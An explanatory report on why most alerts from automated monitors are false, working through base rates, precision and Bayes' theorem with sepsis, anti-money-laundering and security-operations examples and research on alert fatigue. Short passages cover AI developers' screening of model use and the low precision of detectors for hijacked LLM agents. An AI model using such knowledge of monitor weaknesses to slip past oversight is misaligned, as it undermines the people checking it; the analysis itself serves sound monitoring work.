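# Rising false alerts and declining true-positive rates in automated monitoring systems

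## What an alert's error rates mean, and why most alerts about rare events are false

Automated monitoring systems check more cases than people could and pick out a few for people to review. Hospitals use them on patient records to catch deterioration early, banks use them on payments to find money laundering, and companies use them on network activity to spot intruders. AI developers now screen the use of their models in much the same way. These systems, or monitors, score each case and raise an alert when the score passes a set level. A reviewer, such as a nurse, bank investigator or security analyst, then decides whether the alert points to a real problem.

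In published figures, false alerts outnumber true ones by between three to one and about fifty to one, and the balance can worsen while a monitor is in use. Reviewers who have seen many false alerts come to ignore some of the true ones, so people can catch fewer cases with a monitor that flags more. The error rates that developers usually quote differ from the rate that reviewers experience.

### From data to recorded outcome

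A patient arrives at an emergency department with an infection that may turn into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction that doctors need to treat quickly. Many US hospitals watch for sepsis with the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which turns 66 features of the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each health system chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert; Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation. The alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment, and the clinician examines the patient before deciding. Researchers later judge the alert by whether the record shows that the patient met the clinical criteria for sepsis.

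The same score means different things at different hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each running a locally tuned copy of the model. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of its sepsis cases, and another needed 37.

At the bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), incoming transactions are checked against 70 to 100 rule-based scenarios, and a transaction that fits one of them raises an alert. A machine-learning model then gives each alert from the simpler scenarios a score between 1 and 100. The bank automatically closes the lowest-scoring alerts, has a dedicated team evaluate those closures, and uses the scores to decide which alerts investigators should see first. An investigator who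 finds an alert suspicious must file a suspicious activity report, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021). The recorded outcome is therefore the investigator's opinion and seldom a proven crime. This is one reason people disagree about what counts as a false alert.

On a computer network, the case is an event such as a suspicious login. Microsoft has described the routine in its security operations centre, the team that watches the company's systems for attacks. A detection tool picks up a likely attack, and the case-management system opens an incident in the analysts' queue. An analyst takes on the incident, identifies the affected machines, and traces events back to the point of entry and forward to anything else the attacker may have touched. Often the analyst asks the user whether they were responsible for the activity. The cause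 may be a malicious actor, an ordinary business process or an innocent mistake, and the analyst records it in the case file with the evidence.

AI developers use a similar sequence to monitor their products. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that flag conversations or accounts for possible violence. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for deeper investigation or ban the account, and when they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI reverses enforcement actions, such as bans, after successful appeals, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes combining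 classifiers with human review.

Outcome data from this last setting are scarce. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. A count of referrals cannot show how often the monitor was right. Working that out requires at least the number of alerts, and a full assessment requires four counts.

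### Four counts and the rates built on them

Suppose a monitor sees 100,000 cases a month, of which 100 are real. It flags 80 of the real cases. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false alerts.

| | Real cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 true positives | 999 false positives | 1,079 |
| No alert | 20 false negatives | 98,901 true negatives | 98,921 |
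| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real, in this example 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Three other rates come from different parts of the table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Machine-learning researchers also call it recall.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 99% in this example.
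- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real cases: 80 of 1,079, or 7.4%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. Reviewers see only the alerts, which are in the table's top row, so they get a rough sense of precision from every shift. The 20 missed cases are in the second row among 98,901 harmless ones, and nobody reviews that row unless the organisation makes a special effort.

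People use "true-positive rate" for two of these numbers, which causes much confusion. In statistics and machine learning, including in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), it means sensitivity. Security practitioners often use it to mean precision. The security company Expel, in *How do you reduce false positives in SOC operations?*, defines it as the percentage of alerts that represent genuine threats. Microsoft also means precision when it recommends a standard of "90% true positive" for alerts that require an analyst's response, so nine in ten of those alerts should be real. The monitor in the table has a true-positive rate of 80% in the first sense and 7.4% in the second. The rest of this report uses only the terms "sensitivity" and "precision".

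"False-positive rate" is also ambiguous. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* cites rates "around 95–98%" for banks. This is the share of alerts that are false, which corresponds to a precision of 2% to 5%. It can't be the share of harmless transactions flagged, because banks would then be flagging nearly every payment.

Accuracy and negative predictive value also look reassuring for rare events but are not very informative. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly. The example monitor scores 98.98%, but a monitor that never raised an alert would score 99.9% and catch nothing. For this reason, *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* treats precision as the measure that exposes the problem. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. It is 99.98% in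 the example, even though the monitor misses a fifth of the real cases, because real cases are so rare.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

The example's precision follows from its other three rates, and the general rule takes only a few steps to derive. Pick a case at random. The chance that it is real and flagged equals the base rate times the sensitivity. The chance that it is harmless and flagged equals one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Every alert belongs to one of those two groups, so the chance of any alert at all is their sum. Precision is the first group's share of that sum:

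**precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)**

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alert given a real case into the probability of a real case given an alert. With the example's numbers, the first group is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 and the second is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. Dividing 0.0008 by the sum, 0.01079, gives a 7.4% probability that an alert is real.

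A rearranged version makes it easier to see what matters most:

**true alerts per false alert = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)**

The first factor is the ratio of real cases to harmless ones, which is 1 to 999 in the example. The second describes the monitor, which is 80 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one. Real cases are so rare that multiplying the two factors still gives only about one true alert for every 12.5 false ones.

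Within the second factor, lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision much more than raising sensitivity can. Raising sensitivity to its maximum of 100% would lift the example's precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. The false-positive rate can keep falling towards zero. It would have to be about 0.08% for half of all alerts to be real, and roughly 0.009%, or one false alert for every 11,000 harmless cases, to meet Microsoft's 90% standard. In practice the two rates are linked, because lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones.

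People find this result hard to believe. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits the term to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work. The usual example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, used for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

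OpenAI used the same comparison in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) when explaining why it accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. The base rates it estimated were low, on either side of the example's 0.1%. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

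A monitor with 7.4% precision can still be useful. A reviewer who opened 1,079 cases at random would expect to find one real case, while reviewing 1,079 alerts finds 80. For a doctor watching for sepsis, that may be well worth the effort. It depends on how much work each review takes, how much harm a missed case causes, and whether the reviewer still takes alerts seriously after the first thousand.

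### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to security monitoring in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. The site's computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day, which log what users and programs do. Two intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%.

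Axelsson groups the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the monitor raises about one false alarm a day. If it also catches both intrusions, two alarms in three are real, a precision of 66%. (The 1999 paper prints this as "0.66%", but explains it as two thirds of all alarms.) A more realistic sensitivity of 70% lowers precision to about 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which would still look excellent in most test reports, the monitor raises 100 false alarms a day, and even with perfect sensitivity only about 2% of the alarms are real.

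Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise attacks does. The false-positive rate should be judged against the number of intrusions one expects to find, because almost any rate looks small against the number of harmless events.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's follow-up article, compared this requirement with published test results. It found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, which would leave between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand correct. Some did much better, and the best detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to meeting the requirement. However, that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson doubted that such traffic tested false alarms hard enough.

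Axelsson also predicted that low precision would quickly "teach" the security officer to ignore all alarms, even where there were few enough to investigate every one. Axelsson acknowledged that the evidence for this was thinner than for the arithmetic. Nobody had run experiments on the question in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and inferred from them that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Banks keep teams investigating alerts of which 2% to 5% are real, so the point at which people stop responding must vary a good deal with the setting and with what the law or an employer demands.

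The numbers for the imaginary site were also assumptions, and the model treats every intrusion as equally hard to detect. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password might leave traces in far more than ten records, which would give a monitor more chances to detect the intrusion. More realistic assumptions would change the exact percentages, but a detector whose false-positive rate is a hundred times too high would still produce mostly false alerts.

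### The same arithmetic in working monitors

Sepsis alerts provide a good check on the formula because Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems to give a sensitivity of 60%. Of the formula's inputs, only the base rate and the false-positive rate differ between the systems.

| Health system | Base rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
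| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth's monitor had the lowest false-positive rate, a third of Oregon's, but its precision was still lower because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. If sepsis had been as common there as at Oregon and the monitor's error rates had stayed the same, about half of its alerts would have been true.

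The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common summary score, would have given the opposite impression. It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four at 0.92, against 0.85 in Oregon. AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, so even when it ranks monitors correctly by skill, a hospital can't tell from it alone how many of its alerts will be real.

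Textbooks usually treat sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test itself, so that only precision changes with the base rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can sometimes vary with the population. For monitors that score whole patient records, they can vary greatly. Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model with a single threshold of 25 on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of sepsis cases and flagged 0.8% of the others. Among those over 69, it caught 67% and flagged 32%. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, yet precision was lower there, at 14% compared with 23%. A lower base rate is sure to reduce precision only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and both differed between these age groups.

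Precision in the same study depended heavily on what was counted as a case. When each hospital stay was counted once, the base rate was 3.3%, the sensitivity 62% and the precision 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues then assessed the hourly predictions by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Precision fell to about 4%, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern. When they assessed individual predictions by whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision was between 2% and 4% at all four health systems.

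Both ways of counting are valid. Counting per patient shows how many of the patients a hospital flags will develop sepsis. Counting per prediction is closer to what a nurse sees when the same patient's score is above the threshold again and again. But the formula works only if all of its inputs use the same unit, so a vendor's per-patient sensitivity can't be combined with a ward's per-prediction count of false alerts. OpenAI's estimates also depend on the unit, with possible signs of psychosis or mania appearing among 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages.

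Monitors for AI agents also produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI system acting on a user's behalf. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its calculated precision was 0.4%.

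The study also varied the harmless cases, for which the formula uses a single false-positive rate. Some were ordinary activity, and 27% were "hard negatives", which the detectors flagged more often. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary activity and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives.

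## How a monitor comes to raise more alerts while fewer of them are right

A monitor's precision can change while an organisation is using it. The monitor in the running example raises 1,079 alerts a month, of which 80 are real. Suppose that a year later it raises about 2,000, and reviewers complain that hardly any of them lead to anything. It may now be catching more real cases than before or fewer, depending on what has changed. The possible causes are easier to separate with a formula for the number of alerts, which multiplies the chance of an alert by the number of cases:

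**alerts = cases × (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)**

The sum in brackets is the denominator of the precision formula. Its first product represents the true alerts, and its second represents the false ones.

The number of cases multiplies both products, so growth alone raises the number of alerts without changing precision. If a bank doubles its customers and the new ones behave just like the old ones, its reviewers get twice as many alerts, but each alert is as likely to be right as before. Precision falls only if something inside the brackets changes. This can happen when someone lowers the threshold, the monitored population shifts, real cases become rarer, or an organisation keeps adding detection rules without retiring any. The table applies each change separately to the running example.

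| Change | Alerts | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,079 | 80 | 999 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Twice as many cases | 2,158 | 160 | 1,998 | 40 | 7.4% |
| Lowered threshold | 3,087 | 90 | 2,997 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Shifted population | 2,073 | 75 | 1,998 | 25 | 3.6% |
| Base rate halved | 1,040 | 40 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.8% |
| Ten rules added | 2,088 | 90 | 1,998 | 10 | 4.3% |

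### A lowered threshold

An organisation that has just missed a serious case has good reason to lower its monitor's alert threshold. In the example, doing so raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The monitor catches ten more real cases, but it also flags 1,998 more harmless ones. Alerts almost triple, and precision falls from 7.4% to 2.9%.

The 2.9% figure overstates the precision of the added alerts because it averages them with the more accurate ones the monitor was already raising. Only ten of the 2,008 added alerts are real cases, a precision of 0.5%. A reviewer finds about one real case in every 13 original alerts, compared with one in every 200 added alerts. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether ten more real cases justify 2,008 more reviews.

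Lowering a monitor's alert threshold normally adds alerts that are less likely to be right than the existing ones. The monitor was already flagging everything above the old threshold, so the added alerts all come from cases with lower scores. If the score is informative, a smaller share of those cases are real.

The ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate is 80 above the old threshold but only 5 in the new band, which contains a further 10% of the real cases and a further 2% of the harmless ones. With 999 harmless cases for every real one, a ratio of 5 means about 200 false alerts for each true one. This ratio is the slope of the receiver operating characteristic curve across that band. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. It is usually steep at first and then flattens.

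There are exceptions, because a monitor can score some real cases too low. One trained on last year's attacks might give a new kind of attack a middling score, leaving a cluster of real cases just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold would then catch those cases while adding relatively few false alerts, but the organisation would know this only if someone had reviewed a sample of cases from just below the threshold.

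### A shifted population

Precision can also fall without any change to the monitor. One cause is data shift, a change in the monitored population or its data that alters how the monitor performs. Suppose a bank's monitor flags bursts of small transfers to new recipients as possible money laundering. If a popular payment app makes such bursts normal, the monitor will flag more honest customers. If launderers switch to a few large transfers, it will flag fewer launderers. The first change raises the false-positive rate, the second lowers sensitivity, and both can happen at once.

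In the shifted version of the example, sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% and the false-positive rate doubles to 2%. Alerts nearly double, from 1,079 to 2,073, while true alerts fall from 80 to 75. To reviewers this looks much like a lowered threshold, since in both cases they get far more alerts and a smaller share are right. But the lowered threshold cuts missed cases from 20 to 10, while the shift increases them to 25. Reviewers see only alerts, so they can't tell from their own work whether the extra effort is reducing missed cases.

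*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured this kind of shift in intensive care. It tested a sepsis model, trained on patients admitted between 2008 and 2010, on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. It expressed the results for a hypothetical 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, in a hospital that acts on any predicted risk above 10%. Compared with the earlier period, the model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the other 89. At the same threshold and base rate, it therefore raised six more alerts in total, while the number of correct alerts fell by one. The figures are rounded to whole patients, so the size of the change is approximate.

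The first wave of COVID-19 changed the patient population much faster. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model generated before and after each of four health systems saw its first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold score of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

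| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. A higher share of patients generally set off alerts at larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses there reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". The university's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19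 patient.

Cancelled elective surgery explains part of the change, because it removed many of the hospitals' healthier patients and left a higher proportion of sick ones. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to about 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% must have come from patients with higher scores than before. The timing also supports this. Most of the fall in patient numbers was over by the second week, but alerts rose by 44% between then and the fifth week, while the number of patients barely changed.

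The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so those higher scores may have been right. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. If many of them developed sepsis, the base rate rose, and precision may have held steady or improved. But precision fell if the model was mistaking ordinary signs of viral illness for sepsis, because its false-positive rate would have risen. Statistical tests can detect a change in a hospital's patients, but only the patients' outcomes could show which of these happened.

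The distinction may have mattered little to the nurses. Wong, Cao and colleagues pointed out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive during staff shortages, and that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. An alert could correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment. Epic has since updated the model, but Wong and colleagues still found a high burden of alerts when they tested the newer version.

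### A falling base rate

When real cases become rarer and the monitor's error rates stay the same, it raises fewer true alerts and almost the same number of false ones as before. Halving the example's base rate leaves 40 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Precision falls to 3.8%, but the total number of alerts also falls slightly, from 1,079 to 1,040. A falling base rate therefore can't explain a surge in alerts by itself.

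A monitor can raise more alerts while a smaller share of them are right if the organisation starts monitoring more people and the base rate falls as a result. Suppose a company adds 100,000 cases a month from a low-risk group, none of them real. The monitor flags 1% of them, the same rate as for other harmless cases, which adds 1,000 false alerts. The monthly total rises from 1,079 to 2,079, while the number of real cases flagged stays at 80. Volume nearly doubles and precision almost halves, although the monitor itself has not changed.

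Base rates can also fall because conditions improve. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved so fast that the model's predictions soon no longer matched how often patients died, a problem statisticians call calibration drift.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem, using a registry of intensive care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. In "level drift", the model still ranks patients correctly but overestimates or underestimates everyone's risk. Re-estimating the baseline risk can correct this. In "structural drift", the predictive factors change in importance, and the model needs rebuilding. In the registry, 15 of 37 risk factors had significantly different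 associations with death in different periods, even after adjustment for other factors, but these changes partly cancelled out. When tested on later patients, the study's model ranked them about as well as before, and its main error was overpredicting death, which is level drift.

Both of these models predict deaths and neither was designed to raise alerts, so they show the mechanism without showing its effect on reviewers. But if a hospital raised an alert whenever predicted risk passed 10%, its reviewers would keep getting alerts about the same kinds of patients after their true risk had fallen to 7%. Anyone who checked only how well the model ranks patients, for instance by calculating its AUROC, could miss the problem.

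A successful monitor can lower the base rate of the events it predicts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that doctors who act on a model's warnings prevent some of the predicted events. If early treatment prevented 30 of the example's 80 flagged cases from developing, the records would show 50 true alerts out of 1,079, and the monitor's measured precision would fall to 4.6% because doctors had acted on its warnings.

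### Rules added and never retired

Many security monitors use thousands of rules instead of one score. Each rule describes a sign of an attack, such as a connection to a known malicious website, and the monitor raises an alert when any rule matches. A new rule can therefore add alerts but can't remove any. Unlike lowering the threshold on a score, adding a rule doesn't necessarily add false alerts, because a rule for a new attack may be more accurate than any rule already in use.

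New rules tend to cause trouble later, when attackers abandon the techniques the rules detect. The last row of the first table assumes ten new rules, each of which catches one real case that the monitor used to miss and flags 0.1% of harmless cases. Together they add ten true alerts and 999 false ones. If attackers then switch to techniques that no rule covers, the ten true alerts disappear but the 999 false ones continue. The monitor catches 80 real cases, as it did before the rules were added, but raises 2,078 alerts instead of 1,079.

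Security organisations let rules accumulate. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) examines a company that monitors hundreds of client networks with its own rules and two commercial collections. The combined set contained 130,000 rules and kept growing. Apart from periodic purges in some of the collections, developers deleted only a small fraction of the rules, and they never modified most of them. Interviews with seven of the company's analysts and rule developers suggest this happened because they had no set guidelines for managing rules, and revised a rule either when they had spare time or when it was raising more alerts than analysts would accept.

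Contributors maintain some public rule collections more actively. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced the histories of 6,859 rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. Contributors had deleted only 7% of the rules in Sigma, a community project, and 13% of those published by the software company Splunk, but they had changed the detection logic of about 56% at least once. Between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between changes that widened coverage and changes that reduced false positives. *Credible Threat Detection* (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026) also found that Sigma's contributors keep tuning rules in response to users' reports of false positives, although their quality control is informal. A rule that nobody deletes may therefore still be maintained. These histories don't show which rules are switched on, since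 any organisation can disable a public rule on its own network.

The number of rules is also a poor guide to the number of alerts. At the company that Vermeer and colleagues studied, the great majority of rules never triggered, and 0.5% of the rules produced more than 80% of the 62 million alerts. A collection can therefore grow to tens of thousands of rules without overwhelming the analysts. Analysts thought only 1.2% of the alerts were worth a closer look, but this burden came mostly from a few hundred rules, so deleting most of the others would hardly have reduced it.

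### Which rules cause the needless work

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what makes a rule noisy. They worked with a commercial security operations centre and analysed data from two of its customers, a large educational institution and an IT services company. The data covered about 290,000 rules, counting each revision separately, and about 30 million alerts over a period the paper gives as both 11 months and 390 days. The centre reported 42 incidents in that time, or one for roughly every 700,000 alerts. The ratio is this low partly because the centre counted an incident only when at least one step of an attack had succeeded, and partly because a single incident can set off many alerts.

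As in the earlier study, a few rules raised most of the alerts. Excluding rules the centre used only for background information, just 791 triggered at all, and about 80% of those raised less than one alert a day. To find out what was wrong with the noisiest rules, the researchers examined 54 of them and interviewed two experts.

One rule raised an alert whenever someone requested an administrator page belonging to ColdFusion, a web development product. Most of the false alerts concerned computers that didn't run ColdFusion and so couldn't be vulnerable. Even on a computer that did, the alert didn't show whether the visitor had got in. Another rule flagged web requests with the default label of software written in the programming language Go. Some malware uses that label, but so do ordinary programs, and one such program could set off an alert with every request it made.

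The researchers then compared 182 rules in six groups, each aimed at a similar threat, to estimate how design affected the number of needless alerts per day. Three features made a significant difference in at least one group:

- **Detecting the attack directly.** In a group of rules for attacks on public-facing software, those that matched the malicious behaviour itself caused 78% fewer needless alerts than those that relied on a proxy, such as a suspicious software label.
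- **Checking for success.** Among rules for Log4j, a widely exploited software flaw, those that triggered only on successful attacks caused 36% fewer.
- **Limiting repeats.** Log4j rules that capped the number of alerts in a given period caused 99% fewer.

The estimates for Log4j come from only nine rules, so their exact size means little. Writing exceptions for known harmless software had no significant effect, perhaps because so few rules had any. Rules that matched a broader pattern to catch variants of an attack caused significantly more needless alerts in three of the groups. Some needless alerts therefore result from wider coverage, as they do when a threshold is lowered.

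Age turned out to be a bad reason to retire a rule. Ten of the 42 incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, and the oldest of these rules had gone unchanged for over nine. A centre that removed every rule that old would have missed almost a quarter of its incidents, and might not have had many fewer alerts. One rule, last updated in 2014, described how the Zeus malware generates web addresses. It raised very few alerts, and it caught an infection by different malware that used a similar technique. New rules also mattered, since four incidents were caught only by rules that were at most a week old.

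The researchers also tested whether redesigning rules could work better than deleting them. They had an experienced analyst at the centre rewrite some of the rules that each caused at least one false positive a day. They first ran the old and new versions on CIC-IDS2017, a standard set of recorded network traffic that includes simulated attacks. Both versions detected the same successful attacks, but the new one raised far fewer alerts. For one type of attack on websites, for example, it raised three instead of 320. The centre then ran both versions on live traffic for 27 days, and the redesigned rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a reduction of 98%.

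That striking reduction applies to rules the researchers had picked for being noisy, so the centre's total workload will have fallen by less. Some of the reduction also came from removing repeats of true alerts. Cutting 320 alerts to three for the same attack saves work but doesn't make the monitor any better at telling attacks from harmless traffic. The new rules also deliberately ignored failed attempts. On the recorded traffic, the old rules raised 46 alerts about an unsuccessful attempt to guess passwords and the new ones raised none, which would be a loss to any team that wants to know who is probing its network.

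The evidence that the new rules miss nothing important comes only from the recorded traffic, because the live test compared only the number of alerts. At the rate of 42 incidents in 390 days, the two customers would have had about three in 27 days, too few to show whether the redesigned rules were missing any. The study also covers a single centre, and its researchers saw no significant change in the overall pattern of the data during the period. It explains why some rules are much noisier than others but doesn't document a decline in precision over time.

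### Where security teams think false alerts come from

Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), published by the security training organisation SANS Institute, suggests that the problem is growing. In it, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% in 2024. The share who said they encountered false positives "very frequently", which the survey defined as more than 80%, rose from 13% to 20%. Over the same year, the share who got detection rules from security vendors rose from 59% to 73%. Lemon attributes the rise in false positives to teams expanding what they detect faster than they tune it. That fits the pattern of rules being added and never retired, but the survey didn't test this explanation, and the increase in complaints could also reflect a different mix of respondents.

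Anvilogic, a security company that sponsors a separate SANS survey of the people who write detection rules, makes a more specific claim. Its *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (2026) says that 66% of false positives "originate from vendor-provided rules", close to the 64% it gives for 2025. This is probably a mistake. The questions printed in Anvilogic's *2025 State of Detection Engineering* (2025) show that the survey asked what challenges people faced when using vendors' rules, and 64% of respondents chose a high false-positive rate. That figure doesn't show what share of false alerts those rules produce. The SANS Institute's *2025 SANS Detection Engineering Survey* (2025) also lists the 64% among the challenges that respondents cited. Introducing *The State of Detection Engineering 2026* for SANS, Williams (2026) summarises the 307 responses but gives no figure for where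 false positives originate.

Records of actual alerts give some support to the complaint about vendors. At Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that Vermeer and colleagues studied, in-house rules had higher precision than the commercial rules it bought, according to NCC Group's *ruling the rules*. Fox-IT's developers tested many of their own rules before using them and revised them more often. They put the commercial rules straight into service, assuming the vendor had already checked them, and never edited them.

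## What repeated false alerts do to the people who review them

False alerts waste reviewers' time, and they do more harm if reviewers who have seen many of them start dismissing real ones. People who run monitors call this alert fatigue, a decline in how often or how carefully people respond to alerts after receiving many, most of them uninformative. Research on alarms offers four explanations for this decline, some of which would apply even to reviewers who aren't tired.

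| Explanation | What reviewers do | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | Respond to about the share of alerts that they expect to be real | Responses follow precision, whatever the number of alerts |
| Rarity | Want stronger evidence before they call an alert real | Reviewers dismiss more real alerts and escalate fewer false ones, but can tell the two apart as well as before |
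| Overload | Run short of time or attention for each alert | Responses get worse as alerts multiply or the work gets more complex, even if precision holds steady |
| Desensitisation | Stop noticing an alert they have seen many times | Responses to a new alert start high and decline with exposure, even if precision and volume hold steady |

All four explanations can apply at once. When a monitoring system is in use, precision, volume and exposure tend to change together, so it is rarely possible to tell from ordinary records which explanations apply. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary one factor at a time.

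### Responding as often as alerts prove right

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that needed both attention and physical control, and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to every alarm or to none.

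Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time and misses three quarters of the true ones. In the running example, where precision is 7.4%, a reviewer who responded to a random 7.4% of alerts would reach about six of the 80 real ones. With the lowered threshold, precision falls to 2.9%, and a reviewer who matched that rate would reach fewer than three of the 90 real ones.

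Those last figures extrapolate far beyond the experiment, whose lowest precision was 25%. Nurses, investigators and analysts can also usually look at the case behind an alert, which changes how people behave. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarise experiments in which operators who knew that a system was unreliable checked its alarms more often, while those who could not check tended to respond to all alarms or to none. Matching therefore probably describes the decision to open an alert better than it describes the judgement that follows.

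### Why people miss rare targets

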